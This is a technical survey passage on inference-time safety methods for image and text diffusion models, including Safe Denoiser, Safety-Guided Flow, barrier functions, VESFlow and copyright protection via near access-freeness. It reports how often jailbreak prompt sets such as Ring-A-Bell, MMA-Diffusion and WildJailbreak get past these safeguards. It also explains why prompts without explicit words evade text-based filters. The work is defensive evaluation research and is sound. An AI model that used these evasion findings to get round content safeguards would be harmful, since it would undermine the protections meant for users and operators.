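In the two-point example, suppose the prompt $c$ asks for the unsafe point, so that $D(x_t, c) = -1$. At state 0 and a guidance weight of 1, the unprotected estimate is −1. With the exact safe denoiser, it is 1 + (−1 − 0.8) = −0.8. The correction is exact for the term it applies to, but it hardly changes the estimate. Kim and colleagues mostly combine Safe Denoiser with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) or with SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embedding. Both methods deal with the prompt itself.

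### Results on nudity prompts

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and NudeNet. Kim and colleagues included two methods that change the model's weights for comparison: Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which fine-tunes the model, and RECE, which edits the weights directly. The three middle columns give attack success rates.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
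|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| ESD | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% | 27.38 | 30.59 |
| RECE | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% | 33.94 | 30.29 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 | 29.10 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 | 30.66 |

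The biggest gain was on MMA-Diffusion, where adding Safe Denoiser to SLD cut the rate from 88.1% to 48.1%. These prompts contain no explicit words about nudity, which makes them hard for a text-based safeguard to catch. Safe Denoiser alone lowered the rate to 63.3%, about the same as SAFREE alone. The best combination still let nearly half of these prompts through, while the later methods Concept Removal Guidance and DSC lowered the rate to about 16 to 17% on the same set.

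Ring-A-Bell has 79 prompts, so the improvement from 27.8% to 12.7% is a drop from 22 images to 10. Kim and colleagues report no error bars, citing a lack of computing resources.

Safe Denoiser adds almost no time to image generation, because comparing the noisy state with stored images requires no extra network call. Generating an image took 3.18 seconds without it and 3.20 with it. SAFREE took 4.22 seconds alone, 4.24 with Safe Denoiser using the 515 images, and 4.29 with Safe Denoiser using 3,000.

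Gains were smaller across a wider range of harms. This test used 3,000 images from I2P prompts in all seven categories as the negation set, and 10,000 test prompts from CoPro, a large collection with the same categories. Safe Denoiser alone reduced the average probability of inappropriate content, estimated by the Q16 classifier, from 0.223 to 0.187. Adding it to SAFREE lowered the average only from 0.153 to 0.144 and slightly raised the scores for illegal activity and shocking content.

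On Stable Diffusion 3, the attack success rate for Ring-A-Bell was 30.4% (24 images) without a safeguard, 27.8% (22 images) with SAFREE and 20.3% (16 images) with Safe Denoiser. Safe Denoiser lowered FID from 23.15 to 22.54 and the CLIP score from 31.46 to 31.15.

### When a safeguard improves FID

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE with Safe Denoiser had a better FID than no safeguard, and Safe Denoiser also improved FID on Stable Diffusion 3. Adding it to SLD barely changed FID, which remained much worse. FID depends on variety as well as quality, so more varied images can improve it even if no single image looks better. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happened here, because strong guidance makes the images for a given prompt too similar and their correction restores some variety. They add that FID may reflect differences too small for anyone to notice.

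The result is good evidence that the safeguard did not ruin everyday pictures, although the CLIP scores suggest that they follow their prompts slightly less closely. The result does not show whether harmless images stayed the same, because an altered picture can look as much like a photograph as the original. Lowering the guidance weight also tends to improve FID up to a point, so a fairer comparison would include the unprotected model at its best guidance weight.

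*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam et al., 2026) measured the change to harmless images more directly, by computing FID against the unprotected model's output. The FID was 8.96 for SAFREE and 7.44 for SAFREE with Safe Denoiser, so adding Safe Denoiser does not seem to alter harmless images further.

### A second test with a different judge

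Kil and colleagues also repeated the safety tests, and Safe Denoiser did much worse. They replaced NudeNet with a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which labelled images as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant. "Not relevant" means that the image no longer shows the kind of scene being tested, such as an image generated from a nudity prompt that contains no recognisable person. The model's labels matched those of human raters on 93% of sexual images and 83% of images overall.

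Kil and colleagues tested adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE, counting both safe and partly unsafe images as successes. The success rate fell from 75.4% to 73.5% on MMA-Diffusion and from 83.5% to 81.0% on Ring-A-Bell, but rose from 87.3% to 90.1% on UnlearnDiff. The MMA-Diffusion result is hard to reconcile with the 13-point improvement that Kim and colleagues measured on the same kind of prompts. Kil and colleagues used a different sampler, were promoting a competing method, and did not count a change from partly unsafe to safe as an improvement. The scoring rule does not fully explain the difference, because the share of fully unsafe images on MMA-Diffusion also rose, from 20.2% to 23.7%.

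Their results on I2P point to a different problem. The table covers three harm categories, with 60 prompts each:

| Prompts | Safeguard | Safe or partly unsafe | Fully unsafe | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | SAFREE | 36.7% | 61.7% | 1.7% |
| | SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 38.3% | 8.3% | 53.3% |
| Illegal activity | SAFREE | 35.0% | 61.7% | 3.3% |
| | SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 38.3% | 8.3% | 53.3% |
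| Harassment | SAFREE | 28.3% | 70.0% | 1.7% |
| | SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 31.7% | 26.7% | 41.7% |

Fully unsafe images became much rarer, but nearly all of them were replaced by pictures with little connection to the prompt. This would be a great success if measured only with a detector of harmful images. An irrelevant picture may be acceptable for a service that would otherwise refuse such prompts, but it is useless to a user with a legitimate request.

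The competing method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance, pairs each unwanted idea with a harmless replacement, such as "naked body" with "clothed person". It finds the part of the picture where the unwanted idea appears and steers only that part towards the replacement. The example images only help locate that part, and text determines the direction of steering. The method's success rate was 84.2% on MMA-Diffusion. Across the seven I2P categories, it averaged 73.6% with example images and 65.0% without them, compared with 57.6% for SAFREE with Safe Denoiser. Generating an image with Example-Based Spatial Guidance takes about 5.3 times as long as generating one with no safeguard.

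### Tests without a prompt, and Sparse Repellency

The theorem applies most directly to a model without prompts, so Kim and colleagues tested the method on one trained on photographs of faces. They used 1,000 pictures of women as the negation set and applied the correction at every timestep. An exact safe denoiser would have produced no women, but the share of generated faces that a classifier labelled female fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%. Part of the shortfall may be because the negation set came from a different photo collection, but the approximations clearly lose most of the theorem's effect.

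They compared this with Sparse Repellency, an earlier method that also steers away from example images. It draws a ball of radius $r$ around each protected image $x^{(n)}$ and acts only when the predicted clean image is inside one:

$$D + \sum_n \max\left(0,\; \frac{r}{\lVert D - x^{(n)}\rVert} - 1\right)(D - x^{(n)})$$

With a single protected image, the formula moves a prediction inside the ball straight out to its surface. If the prediction is 2 units from the image and the radius is 3, the factor is 0.5 and the new distance is 3. A prediction outside the ball doesn't change. This suits a rule such as "do not copy this photograph", which depends on distance from one picture. It works less well for blocking nudity, because two nude pictures can be very far apart. Where balls overlap, the pushes add up and can move the prediction a long way.

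On the face model, Sparse Repellency reduced the female share a little further, to 53.1%, but produced visible artefacts. It also worsened FID, measured against photographs of men, from 109 to 131, while Safe Denoiser improved it to 97. Using only men as the reference favours any method that produces fewer women, so Safe Denoiser's improvement partly reflects the same drop in the female share.

An experiment that removed one class from an ImageNet model, using pictures of Chihuahuas as the negation set, shows how much these methods can harm unrelated images. When the model was asked for a Chihuahua without a safeguard, a classifier recognised 68% of its images as Chihuahuas. Safe Denoiser and Sparse Repellency both reduced this to zero. On the other 999 classes, the share of images recognised as the requested class fell from 76% to 14% with Safe Denoiser and to 1% with Sparse Repellency.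 A model that fails at six out of seven harmless requests is of little use, although Kim and colleagues present the result as a success for Safe Denoiser over Sparse Repellency. A gentler setting might have been a fairer test of both methods.

### Estimating the odds instead of tuning a constant

Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, estimate the density ratio that Safe Denoiser replaces with a constant. They start from a distribution $p_+$ to promote and another, $p_-$, to avoid, and aim for

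$$(1+a)\,p_+ - a\,p_-$$

with $a > 0$. This can be negative in places, so it is not always a probability distribution. The sampler follows the velocity

$$v_+ + \lambda\,(v_+ - v_-), \qquad \lambda = \frac{a\,r}{(1+a) - a\,r}, \qquad r = \frac{p_-(x_t)}{p_+(x_t)}$$

Safe Denoiser's theorem is the special case where $p_+$ is all the data, $p_-$ is the unsafe data, and $a = Z_{\text{unsafe}}/Z_{\text{safe}}$, which makes $\lambda$ equal to $\beta^*$. In the two-point example, $a$ is 1/9. With a larger $a$, the target becomes negative wherever unsafe data dominates. Liao and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, the exact sampler almost never enters those regions. The weight grows without limit at their edge and pushes samples back. In practice, the sampler takes finite steps and caps the weight, which weakens this effect.

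The ratio $r$ can come from a classifier trained on noisy images, or from an estimate that the sampler updates as it runs. For nudity, Liao and colleagues trained two small add-ons to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one on safe images and one on unsafe ones. The attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell fell from 15.19% to 6.33%, or from 12 to 5 of 79 images. The average nudity probability was 0.180 without a sampling-time safeguard, 0.157 with Safe Denoiser, 0.146 with SAFREE and 0.125 with Signed Rectified Flow. Safe Denoiser was designed to avoid the extra training that the add-ons require.

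The paper also uses Safe Denoiser to stop an ImageNet model from copying its training pictures. Here the unsafe distribution is the training set, so the example images make up the whole distribution instead of a sample from it. Safe Denoiser had an FID of 2.03, compared with 7.41 for Sparse Repellency, at about the same level of protection for the 5% of images closest to a training picture.

### From images to text

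Most diffusion models for text hide words, because a word can't be made slightly noisy the way a pixel can. During training, the code replaces a random share of the words with a mask symbol, and the network learns to predict the originals. To generate text, the sampler starts with a fully masked passage. At each step, the network gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every masked position, and the sampler fills in some of those positions. The sampler works on the whole passage at once, rather than from left to right like an ordinary language model.

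Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, apply the safe denoiser theorem to two text diffusion models, MDLM and the larger LLaDA (8 billion parameters). Here the negation set is a collection of harmful passages. The theorem also applies to text because the network's probabilities are an average too. If each word is represented as a list of zeros with a single one in that word's position, the average of many such lists gives each word's probability.

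Closeness is harder to define. If $\alpha_t$ is the chance that a token is still visible at timestep $t$, the probability that a reference passage $x_0$ would become the current state is

$$q(x_t \mid x_0) = \alpha_t^{\,\text{matching tokens}}\,(1-\alpha_t)^{\,\text{masked tokens}}$$

provided that every visible token matches. One different word makes it zero. Since the model is writing its own text, it soon differs from every reference, and the correction would disappear after a few steps. Yusuf and colleagues therefore give mismatches a small positive score and adjust for the length of the passage.

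They also apply the correction to logarithms of probabilities. Suppose the model gives word A a probability of 0.6 and word B 0.4, while the harmful passages give them 0.9 and 0.1. At a weight of 1, the theorem's formula yields 0.3 and 0.7. At a weight of 3, it yields −0.3 for A. This cannot happen with the exact weight, but it can with an estimated one. The logarithmic version yields 0.2 and 0.8 at a weight of 1, and its probabilities are positive at any weight. But it divides one distribution by a power of another, as negative prompting does, and no longer matches the theorem.

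In the main test, the models continued toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence beginnings from the web, and the classifier Llama Guard judged the results:

| Negation set | Unsafe, MDLM | Unsafe, LLaDA | Quality on harmless prompts, MDLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 19.8% | 0.554 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32.6% | 14.8% | 0.555 |
| ToxiGen | 32.8% | 17.6% | 0.531 |
| BeaverTails | 33.4% | 16.0% | 0.553 |

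The quality column is BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text. The safeguard barely affected this score, but even with the best negation set, about 85% of the unsafe output remained on MDLM and 75% on LLaDA. That set came from the same source as the test prompts, an advantage an operator facing unknown requests would not have.

Adding examples lowered the unsafe rate up to 1,000 passages, but not beyond that. In a separate run on MDLM with a baseline of 37.8%, the rate was 34.8% with 100 passages, 31.2% with 1,000 and 32.8% with 5,000. Yusuf and colleagues think that a very large set dilutes the weight on the passages that matter. The method is faster than alternatives that generate several texts at once. On 100 prompts, it took 18 minutes and left 33% of outputs unsafe, while a particle method related to Feynman–Kac correctors took 8.7 hours and left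 32% unsafe. The unprotected model took 15 minutes, and 42% of its outputs were unsafe.

Results against adversarial prompts depended on the attack. On the WildJailbreak benchmark, the success rate of one attack designed for text diffusion models fell from 45.6% to 29.6% on LLaDA's instruction-following version. A second attack's success rate fell only from 59.5% to 57.4%. For the same harmful requests without an attack, the success rate barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%, but the share of outright refusals fell from 87.4% to 6.6%. The model instead gave mostly answers that the judge considered harmless. The negation set consisted of another language model's responses to harmful requests. If some of those responses were refusals, the correction would have pushed LLaDA away from refusing, which might explain part of the drop.

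This also makes the safety figures harder to trust, since they depend on how a judge treats an answer that engages with a harmful topic. For the second attack on another benchmark, HarmBench, the figure fell from 53.5% to 52.0% under the benchmark's own judge but rose from 58.0% to 60.5% under Llama Guard. Yusuf and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard reacts to the change in style, but they cannot rule out a real loss of safety without human raters.

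The safeguard was better at preventing MDLM from reproducing its training text. When a random 10% of each passage was hidden, the share of passages that an attacker could recover at least half the time, given 10,000 attempts, fell from 62% to 11%. When only 3% was hidden, the share stayed at 100%, presumably because the visible text nearly determines the missing words.

Yusuf and colleagues state that their method is not a safety certificate, and they give no bound on how far it departs from the exact formula. Because it mixes the reference passages position by position, it cannot represent harm that comes from a combination of words. Like the image version, it estimates only the harmful half of the odds, so it cannot distinguish a text that resembles the harmful examples from one that resembles everything, and the constant needs retuning for each model and negation set. They suggest adding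 a modest set of known-safe passages to estimate the safe half.

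## Safety-Guided Flow: when during sampling to intervene

Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), like Safe Denoiser, steers sampling away from example unsafe images. In *Safety-Guided Flow*, Kim, Kim and Park (2026) argue that this push should be strongest in the first denoising steps and then fade. Safe Latent Diffusion instead uses a warm-up period that leaves the first steps unguided to preserve the image's composition. Both designs are based on the observation that a sampler settles an image's layout before its details.

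### What the sampler decides early

*Critical windows* (2024) uses the term "critical window" for a narrow stretch of sampling in which a feature of the final image is decided. Suppose the data form two bell curves in many dimensions, with variance 1 and centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Adding noise for a time $t$ shrinks the centres by a factor $e^{-t}$ and keeps the variance at 1. *Blink of an eye* (2025) shows that the choice between the curves happens around $t = \ln \lVert\mu\rVert$, in a window whose width does not depend on the number of dimensions. At that time, the best guess about which curve the sample will end up in is wrong 16% of the time. The error rate is 36% one unit of time earlier in sampling and 0.3% one unit later. A larger distance between the curves moves the window to a noisier stage, so the sampler settles big differences between images first.

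Mistakes made early in sampling can persist to the end. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), strong early guidance turned an ambiguous dark patch into a fifth cup, which stayed in the final image. With weaker early guidance, the patch faded and the image had four cups.

Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found that ordinary guidance is harmful in the early steps, useful in the middle and mostly unnecessary at the end. Restricting it to the middle improved the best FID on 512-pixel ImageNet images from 1.81 to 1.40. These results are an argument against intervening in the early steps.

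Negative prompts can also act too late. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) proposes that they remove an object by cancelling the ordinary prompt's contribution to it. In one failed removal, the network's attention to the negative prompt reached the right part of the image only at step 8, when the object was nearly complete. But according to the summary of this work in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025), a negative prompt can create the object it names when it pulls towards that object more strongly than the ordinary prompt does.

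These results are compatible because early guidance has a large effect on the image, which helps if the composition itself is unsafe but damages the image if the composition is harmless. The best time to intervene therefore depends partly on how well a safeguard can distinguish unsafe compositions from harmless ones.

### The push away from examples

SGF measures the distance from unsafe content with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two collections differ. It uses a closeness score for pairs of images, $k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average closeness within the first collection, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. In SGF, one collection is the single image being generated and the other is the negation set $y_1, \dots, y_N$, so only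 the last term changes with the image:

$$E(x) = \text{constant} - \frac{2}{N}\sum_i k(x, y_i)$$

$E$ is larger when the image is further from the unsafe examples. Its gradient gives the direction of the push:

$$\nabla E(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, Z(x)\left[x - \sum_i w_i\, y_i\right]$$

$Z$ is the average closeness to the examples, and $w_i$ is example $i$'s share of the total. The bracketed term points away from a weighted average of the examples, with the closest ones weighted most. At each step in the chosen window, the sampler adds $\lambda(t)\nabla E$ to the predicted clean image.

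With one example and $\sigma = 1$, the push has strength $2d\,e^{-d^2/2}$ at distance $d$. This is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5, 1.21 at 1, 0.54 at 2 and 0.07 at 3. An exact copy of the example gets no push, because every direction leads away from the example equally.

Safe Denoiser's practical algorithm pushes in the same direction and also multiplies by the average closeness, so the two pushes differ only by a constant when their widths match. This is not true of the exact safe denoiser theorem, because its weight also depends on how likely the state is under safe data.

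SGF is less closely linked to Sparse Repellency, which pushes images out of a ball of radius $r$ around each example. Kim, Kim and Park choose $\sigma$ so that the two forces are equal at one distance, then switch SGF's force off outside the ball. At other distances the forces differ. Even matching them at one distance isn't always possible. With equal strength settings and the radius of 200 used in their tests, no $\sigma$ makes the forces equal at a distance of 100.

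In practice, SGF differs from Safe Denoiser mainly in its schedule and in how it sets $\sigma$. The published code recalculates $\sigma$ at every step so that an example at the typical distance of the second to fourth closest examples has a closeness of 0.05, however far away they are. The push therefore weakens only slowly as an image moves away from the negation set, and harmless images receive some of it, though stopping the push early limits the damage.

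### Barrier functions, from robots to images

The theory behind SGF's schedule comes from robotics. A control barrier function $b(x)$ is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a round obstacle with centre $c$ and radius $r$, $b(x) = \lVert x-c\rVert^2 - r^2$ works. The controller then has to satisfy

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -a\,b$$

for some positive constant $a$. Take a robot at distance $b$ from a wall, with $a = 1$. At a distance of 2 it may approach at a speed of up to 2, and at 0.1 only at 0.1, so it never crosses the wall. If it starts 3 units beyond the wall, it must move back at a speed of at least 3.

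*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the condition to a diffusion model that generates whole paths for a robot. Here the time in the formula is denoising time. The path begins as noise and usually passes through obstacles, so the barrier has to bring it into the safe region before sampling ends. After each denoising step, the sampler solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that finds, among the changes that meet the condition, the one closest to the model's own.

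In a maze, the measure of constraint satisfaction, which should be at least zero, improved from −0.98 to about −0.0000002. The remaining violation may come from rounding or the gaps between steps. The planning score fell from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81, although scores varied widely between runs, and each denoising step took about 15 times as long. In a robot-arm test, adding the constraints raised the reward from 0.65 to 0.93, possibly by preventing collisions.

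A strict barrier can trap a path on the wrong side of an obstacle while it is still mostly noise. One of SafeDiffuser's variants therefore starts with a loose constraint and tightens it. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, build a guarantee for stochastic samplers on a similar idea. They add an allowance $\varepsilon_k$ to the barrier $h$, large enough at the start to cover the initial violation and shrinking to zero at the end. Steps count down to 0, and each must satisfy

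$$h(x_{k-1}) + \varepsilon_{k-1} \ge (1 - a\,\Delta t)\,[h(x_k) + \varepsilon_k]$$

where $a\,\Delta t \le 1$. If the bracket starts at or above zero, it stays there, and since $\varepsilon_0 = 0$ the finished sample has $h(x_0) \ge 0$. The sampler can meet the condition despite the random noise because the computer draws the noise before choosing the correction $u_k$.

They also prove an upper bound on how far the corrections shift the model's output distribution, measured by KL divergence:

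$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \frac12\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \frac{\lVert u_k\rVert^2}{g_k^2}\,\Delta t\right]$$

where $g_k$ is the strength of the sampler's random noise. If the noise is ten times stronger, the same correction adds a hundredth as much to the bound. This is a second argument for acting early, based on preserving the model's distribution instead of on safety.

In practice, the program solves a linear approximation of the condition. Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound the accumulated error, but they observed no violations in the final samples of their main experiments. One experiment placed a particular picture of a window at a fixed position in generated bedrooms. Another required a robot's movements to be smooth, which reduced violations from 14 per episode to zero without lowering the reward. Time per sample rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

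### What "not harmful" lacks

The guarantee is possible for these constraints because a computer can evaluate the formula on any sample and find the direction that improves it. No comparable formula exists for "not harmful". Gadginmath and colleagues tried image classifiers and CLIP scores as barriers, and several attempts failed. The classifiers sometimes labeled unsafe samples safe with high confidence, so the safeguard did nothing because the condition appeared to hold. The theorem still holds in such a case, but it only guarantees a high classifier score, which a harmful picture can also receive.

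In Stable Diffusion 1.5, even the exact window picture came out blurred and discoloured. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder that turns latents into images, because it has no exact inverse. But they computed their barrier on the decoded image, so a final value above zero would have meant that the picture was right. The linear approximation seems a likelier cause, since the decoder is far from linear.

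SGF does not compute a barrier at all. Its proof assumes that some function $h$ separates safe from unsafe states, and that the push from the examples raises it. In time $s$, which runs from noise at 0 to the image at 1, the proof makes two assumptions near the boundary:

$$\nabla h \cdot \nabla E \ge \mu > 0, \qquad |\nabla h \cdot f| \le L(s)\,|h|$$

where $f$ is the unguided model's motion. The first says that moving away from the examples always means moving towards safety. With 515 nude pictures as the negation set, this would fail for an image that moves away from all of them and towards a different kind of nudity. The second says that the model's own motion across the boundary vanishes as it gets there. Taken literally, it means that an unguided sampler could never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Kim, Kim and Park call it a strong assumption, but consider it reasonable because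 a sampler makes small changes near the end.

From these assumptions they derive a lower bound on safety at a deadline $s_c$:

$$h(x_{s_c}) \ge e^{\int_0^{s_c} L}\, h(x_0) + \mu \int_0^{s_c} e^{\int_u^{s_c} L}\, \beta(u)\, du$$

where $\beta(u)$ is the strength of the push at time $u$. The exponential weight is larger for earlier pushes. With $L = 1$ and a deadline of 1, a push at the start counts 2.7 times as much as one just before the deadline. For a state that the model is carrying deeper into unsafe territory, this makes sense, because an early push also prevents later drift.

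However, the proof assumes that the model's motion contributes at least $L\,h$ to the change in $h$, which follows from the second assumption only while $h$ is negative. Once the state is safe, the model may reduce its margin at the rate $L\,h$, and later pushes then have more effect than earlier ones. For example, suppose $h = x$, the model moves $x$ at velocity $-x$, and a constant push of 0.58 is applied, starting from $x = 0$. With $\mu = 1$, the bound guarantees a margin of 1 at $s = 1$, but the state reaches only 0.37. The theorem therefore supports early guidance for states that are still unsafe, but not for all states near the boundary.

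Switching the push off after the deadline also assumes that the unguided model keeps a safe image safe. This assumption can fail for exact constraints. When Gadginmath and colleagues released control for the last 5% of sampling, their window picture stayed intact. Releasing it for the last 30% lost the fine lines in the glass, and releasing it for the last 90% lost the window altogether. Nudity depends less on fine detail, so early control may be enough to prevent it, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

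### The timing experiments

Kim, Kim and Park tested the schedule by adding SGF to SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They varied the window in three ways: lengthening it at constant strength, lengthening it while keeping the total push constant, and moving a fixed-length window to later steps. On all three sets of nudity prompts, the attack success rate was lowest when the window covered the first 20% or 40% of sampling, and it rose when the window was longer or later. Safe Denoiser showed the same pattern with one exception.

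The rise at constant strength is surprising because a longer window only adds guidance, and nothing in the theorem implies that extra guidance is harmful. Kim, Kim and Park suggest that prolonged guidance destabilises denoising. In a two-dimensional example, stopping halfway brought the samples slightly closer to the desired distribution than continuing to the end. But guidance in the timing experiments was 4 to 20 times as strong as in the main tests, so late guidance might be less harmful at ordinary strength.

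The main tests used a window covering the first 40% of sampling, with the same 515 examples, prompts and NudeNet cut-off as Safe Denoiser:

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 | 29.10 |
| SLD + SGF | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 | 30.66 |
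| SAFREE + SGF | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 | 30.36 |

SGF lowered every attack success rate and slightly worsened every quality score. The adaptive width and different strength may have contributed as much to the improvement as the timing, because Safe Denoiser also acts only early, in the first 22% of sampling. SGF's lowest attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion, 29.7%, is still well above those of Concept Removal Guidance and Decoupled Safety Control.

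A test of copying shows a clearer trade-off. Kim, Kim and Park trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it reproduced its training pictures, then used those pictures as the negation set. The similarity column gives the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images:

| Part of sampling with SGF | Similarity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 41.19 | 31.78 |
| First 20% | 0.338 | 32.44 | 30.93 |
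| First 40% | 0.328 | 35.66 | 30.93 |
| First 60% | 0.334 | 36.97 | 31.15 |
| First 80% | 0.324 | 40.35 | 31.32 |
| First 95% | 0.317 | 43.07 | 31.35 |

Intervening during the first 20% of sampling provided most of the protection and the best FID. The longest window prevented copying slightly better, as one would expect if copying also involves details that form late. An operator worried mainly about copyright might accept the longest window's worse FID.

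### Models that sample in four steps

Many recent image models need only a few steps, which leaves little room to schedule when the safeguard intervenes. Choi and Yoon (2026) point out in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* that with four steps, a window covering the first 20% of sampling contains no complete step. Extending the window to every step is not enough, because the safeguard still has to make a few large corrections instead of many small ones, and large corrections can damage the image.

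SGF's code has another problem when sampling takes few steps. It adds fresh noise after each correction, and a short run has too few steps to remove it. On an eight-step version of FLUX, the attack success rate for Ring-A-Bell was 64.6% without a safeguard and 81.0% with SGF's noisiest variant. A version that added no noise lowered the rate to 60.8%, only three fewer images out of 79 than without a safeguard.

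Choi and Yoon's method, VESFlow, changes the velocity that a flow-matching model predicts. It aims for the velocity the model would have if the finished image were known to be safe. By Bayes' rule, this requires the gradient of the log-probability of a safe result, which VESFlow estimates by running a safety classifier on the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$. If $g$ is the classifier's probability that this image is unsafe, the change in velocity is

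$$\Delta v = \frac{t}{1-t}\;\frac{\nabla g(\hat x_0)}{1 - g(\hat x_0)}$$

multiplied by a strength setting. The sampler moves against the velocity, so adding $\Delta v$ lowers $g$. The second fraction grows as $g$ approaches 1, as in the exact rule for negation. The first fraction concentrates the correction in the noisy early steps. It is 9 at $t = 0.9$, 1 at $t = 0.5$ and infinite at $t = 1$, where sampling starts, so Choi and Yoon cap it.

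The table gives attack success rates for methods including Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG) and Differential Vector Erasure (DVE), which steers towards a harmless alternative such as "dressed".

| Model | Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | MMA-Diffusion, nudity | Ring-A-Bell, violence | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, 8 steps | None | 64.6% | 66.5% | 82.4% | 62.31 |
| | SGF | 72.2% | 63.2% | 88.4% | 62.22 |
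| | STG | 65.8% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 62.29 |
| | DVE | 29.1% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 61.15 |
| | VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 62.07 |
| MeanFlow, 4 steps | None | 70.9% | 41.7% | 80.8% | 59.95 |
| | SGF | 65.8% | 33.0% | 76.0% | 60.50 |
| | STG | 67.1% | 40.3% | 76.0% | 60.08 |
| | DVE | 57.0% | 33.1% | 68.8% | 64.30 |
| | VESFlow | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49.6% | 59.98 |

VESFlow was by far the best of these at blocking nudity in four steps, but half of the violent prompts still produced violent images. DVE did better on violence with FLUX, although it sometimes replaced the requested scene with an unrelated one. The nudity results are more convincing than many because VESFlow steers with one detector and Choi and Yoon evaluate it with another, NudeNet.

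FID barely changes partly because VESFlow skips prompts that have little in common with a list of unsafe words. When VESFlow applied editing to every prompt, FID on FLUX rose slightly, from 62.3 to 63.6, and the time per image rose from 0.95 to 2.16 seconds.

Skipping the correction at the first step raised the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 26.6% to 58.2% on FLUX and from 15.2% to 26.6% on MeanFlow. Choi and Yoon take this as support for SGF's claim that early guidance matters most. However, their formula puts most of the correction in that step. With four evenly spaced steps and the cap used for MeanFlow, the first step's factor is about 17 and the other three factors add up to about 4. A fairer test would apply an equal correction at each step, then skip one step's correction at a time.

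VESFlow needs a separate classifier for each kind of harm, because one trained on nudity doesn't detect violence. It also runs the classifier on an average of the possible final images, and that average can look safe even when some of the images are not.

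## CPR: switching between two models across timesteps

CPR (Copy-Protected Generation with Retrieval) addresses the copying of protected pictures, a narrower problem than harmful content in general. It combines a model that has access to the pictures with a safe model that does not, and aims to limit how far the output can depart from what the safe model would produce. Two of its three versions do this by switching between the models from one timestep to the next. The limit comes from near access-freeness (NAF), an earlier mathematical standard for copyright protection.

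### A limit measured in bits

Under US copyright law, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to a work and made something substantially similar. A lookalike made without access does not infringe. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn this rule into a comparison between two models. Let $\text{safe}_C$ be a model trained without the protected work $C$. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, every protected work $C$ and every output $y$,

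$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^k\, \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

Summing both sides over all outputs that resemble $C$ shows that the probability of copying also rises by a factor of at most $2^k$. If the safe model produces a lookalike by coincidence once in a billion images and $k$ is 3, the other model does so at most eight times in a billion. The bound holds for any set of outputs, including the set of harmful ones, so nobody has to define resemblance in advance.

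A weaker version limits the average of $\log_2(p/\text{safe}_C)$, which is the KL divergence, instead of its maximum. This average can be small even if rare outputs have a very large ratio, so the bound requires the log-ratio to usually be close to its mean, and adds the probability that it is not.

### CP-Δ and CP-k

Vyas and colleagues' first algorithm, CP-Δ, splits the training data in two so that each protected work appears in only one half. It trains a model on each half, $q_1$ and $q_2$, so for any given work one of the two is safe. Its output distribution is

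$$p \propto \min(q_1, q_2) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \propto \sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

The first satisfies the maximum version of NAF and the second, a geometric mean, satisfies the KL version. Both keep what the models agree on, and a memorised picture is something only one of them knows. Suppose each model has memorised a different picture, which makes up 20% of its own output and a millionth of the other's, and the rest of their output is identical:

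| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 20% | 0.0001% | 0.000125% | 0.056% |
| Picture B | 0.0001% | 20% | 0.000125% | 0.056% |
| Everything else | 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

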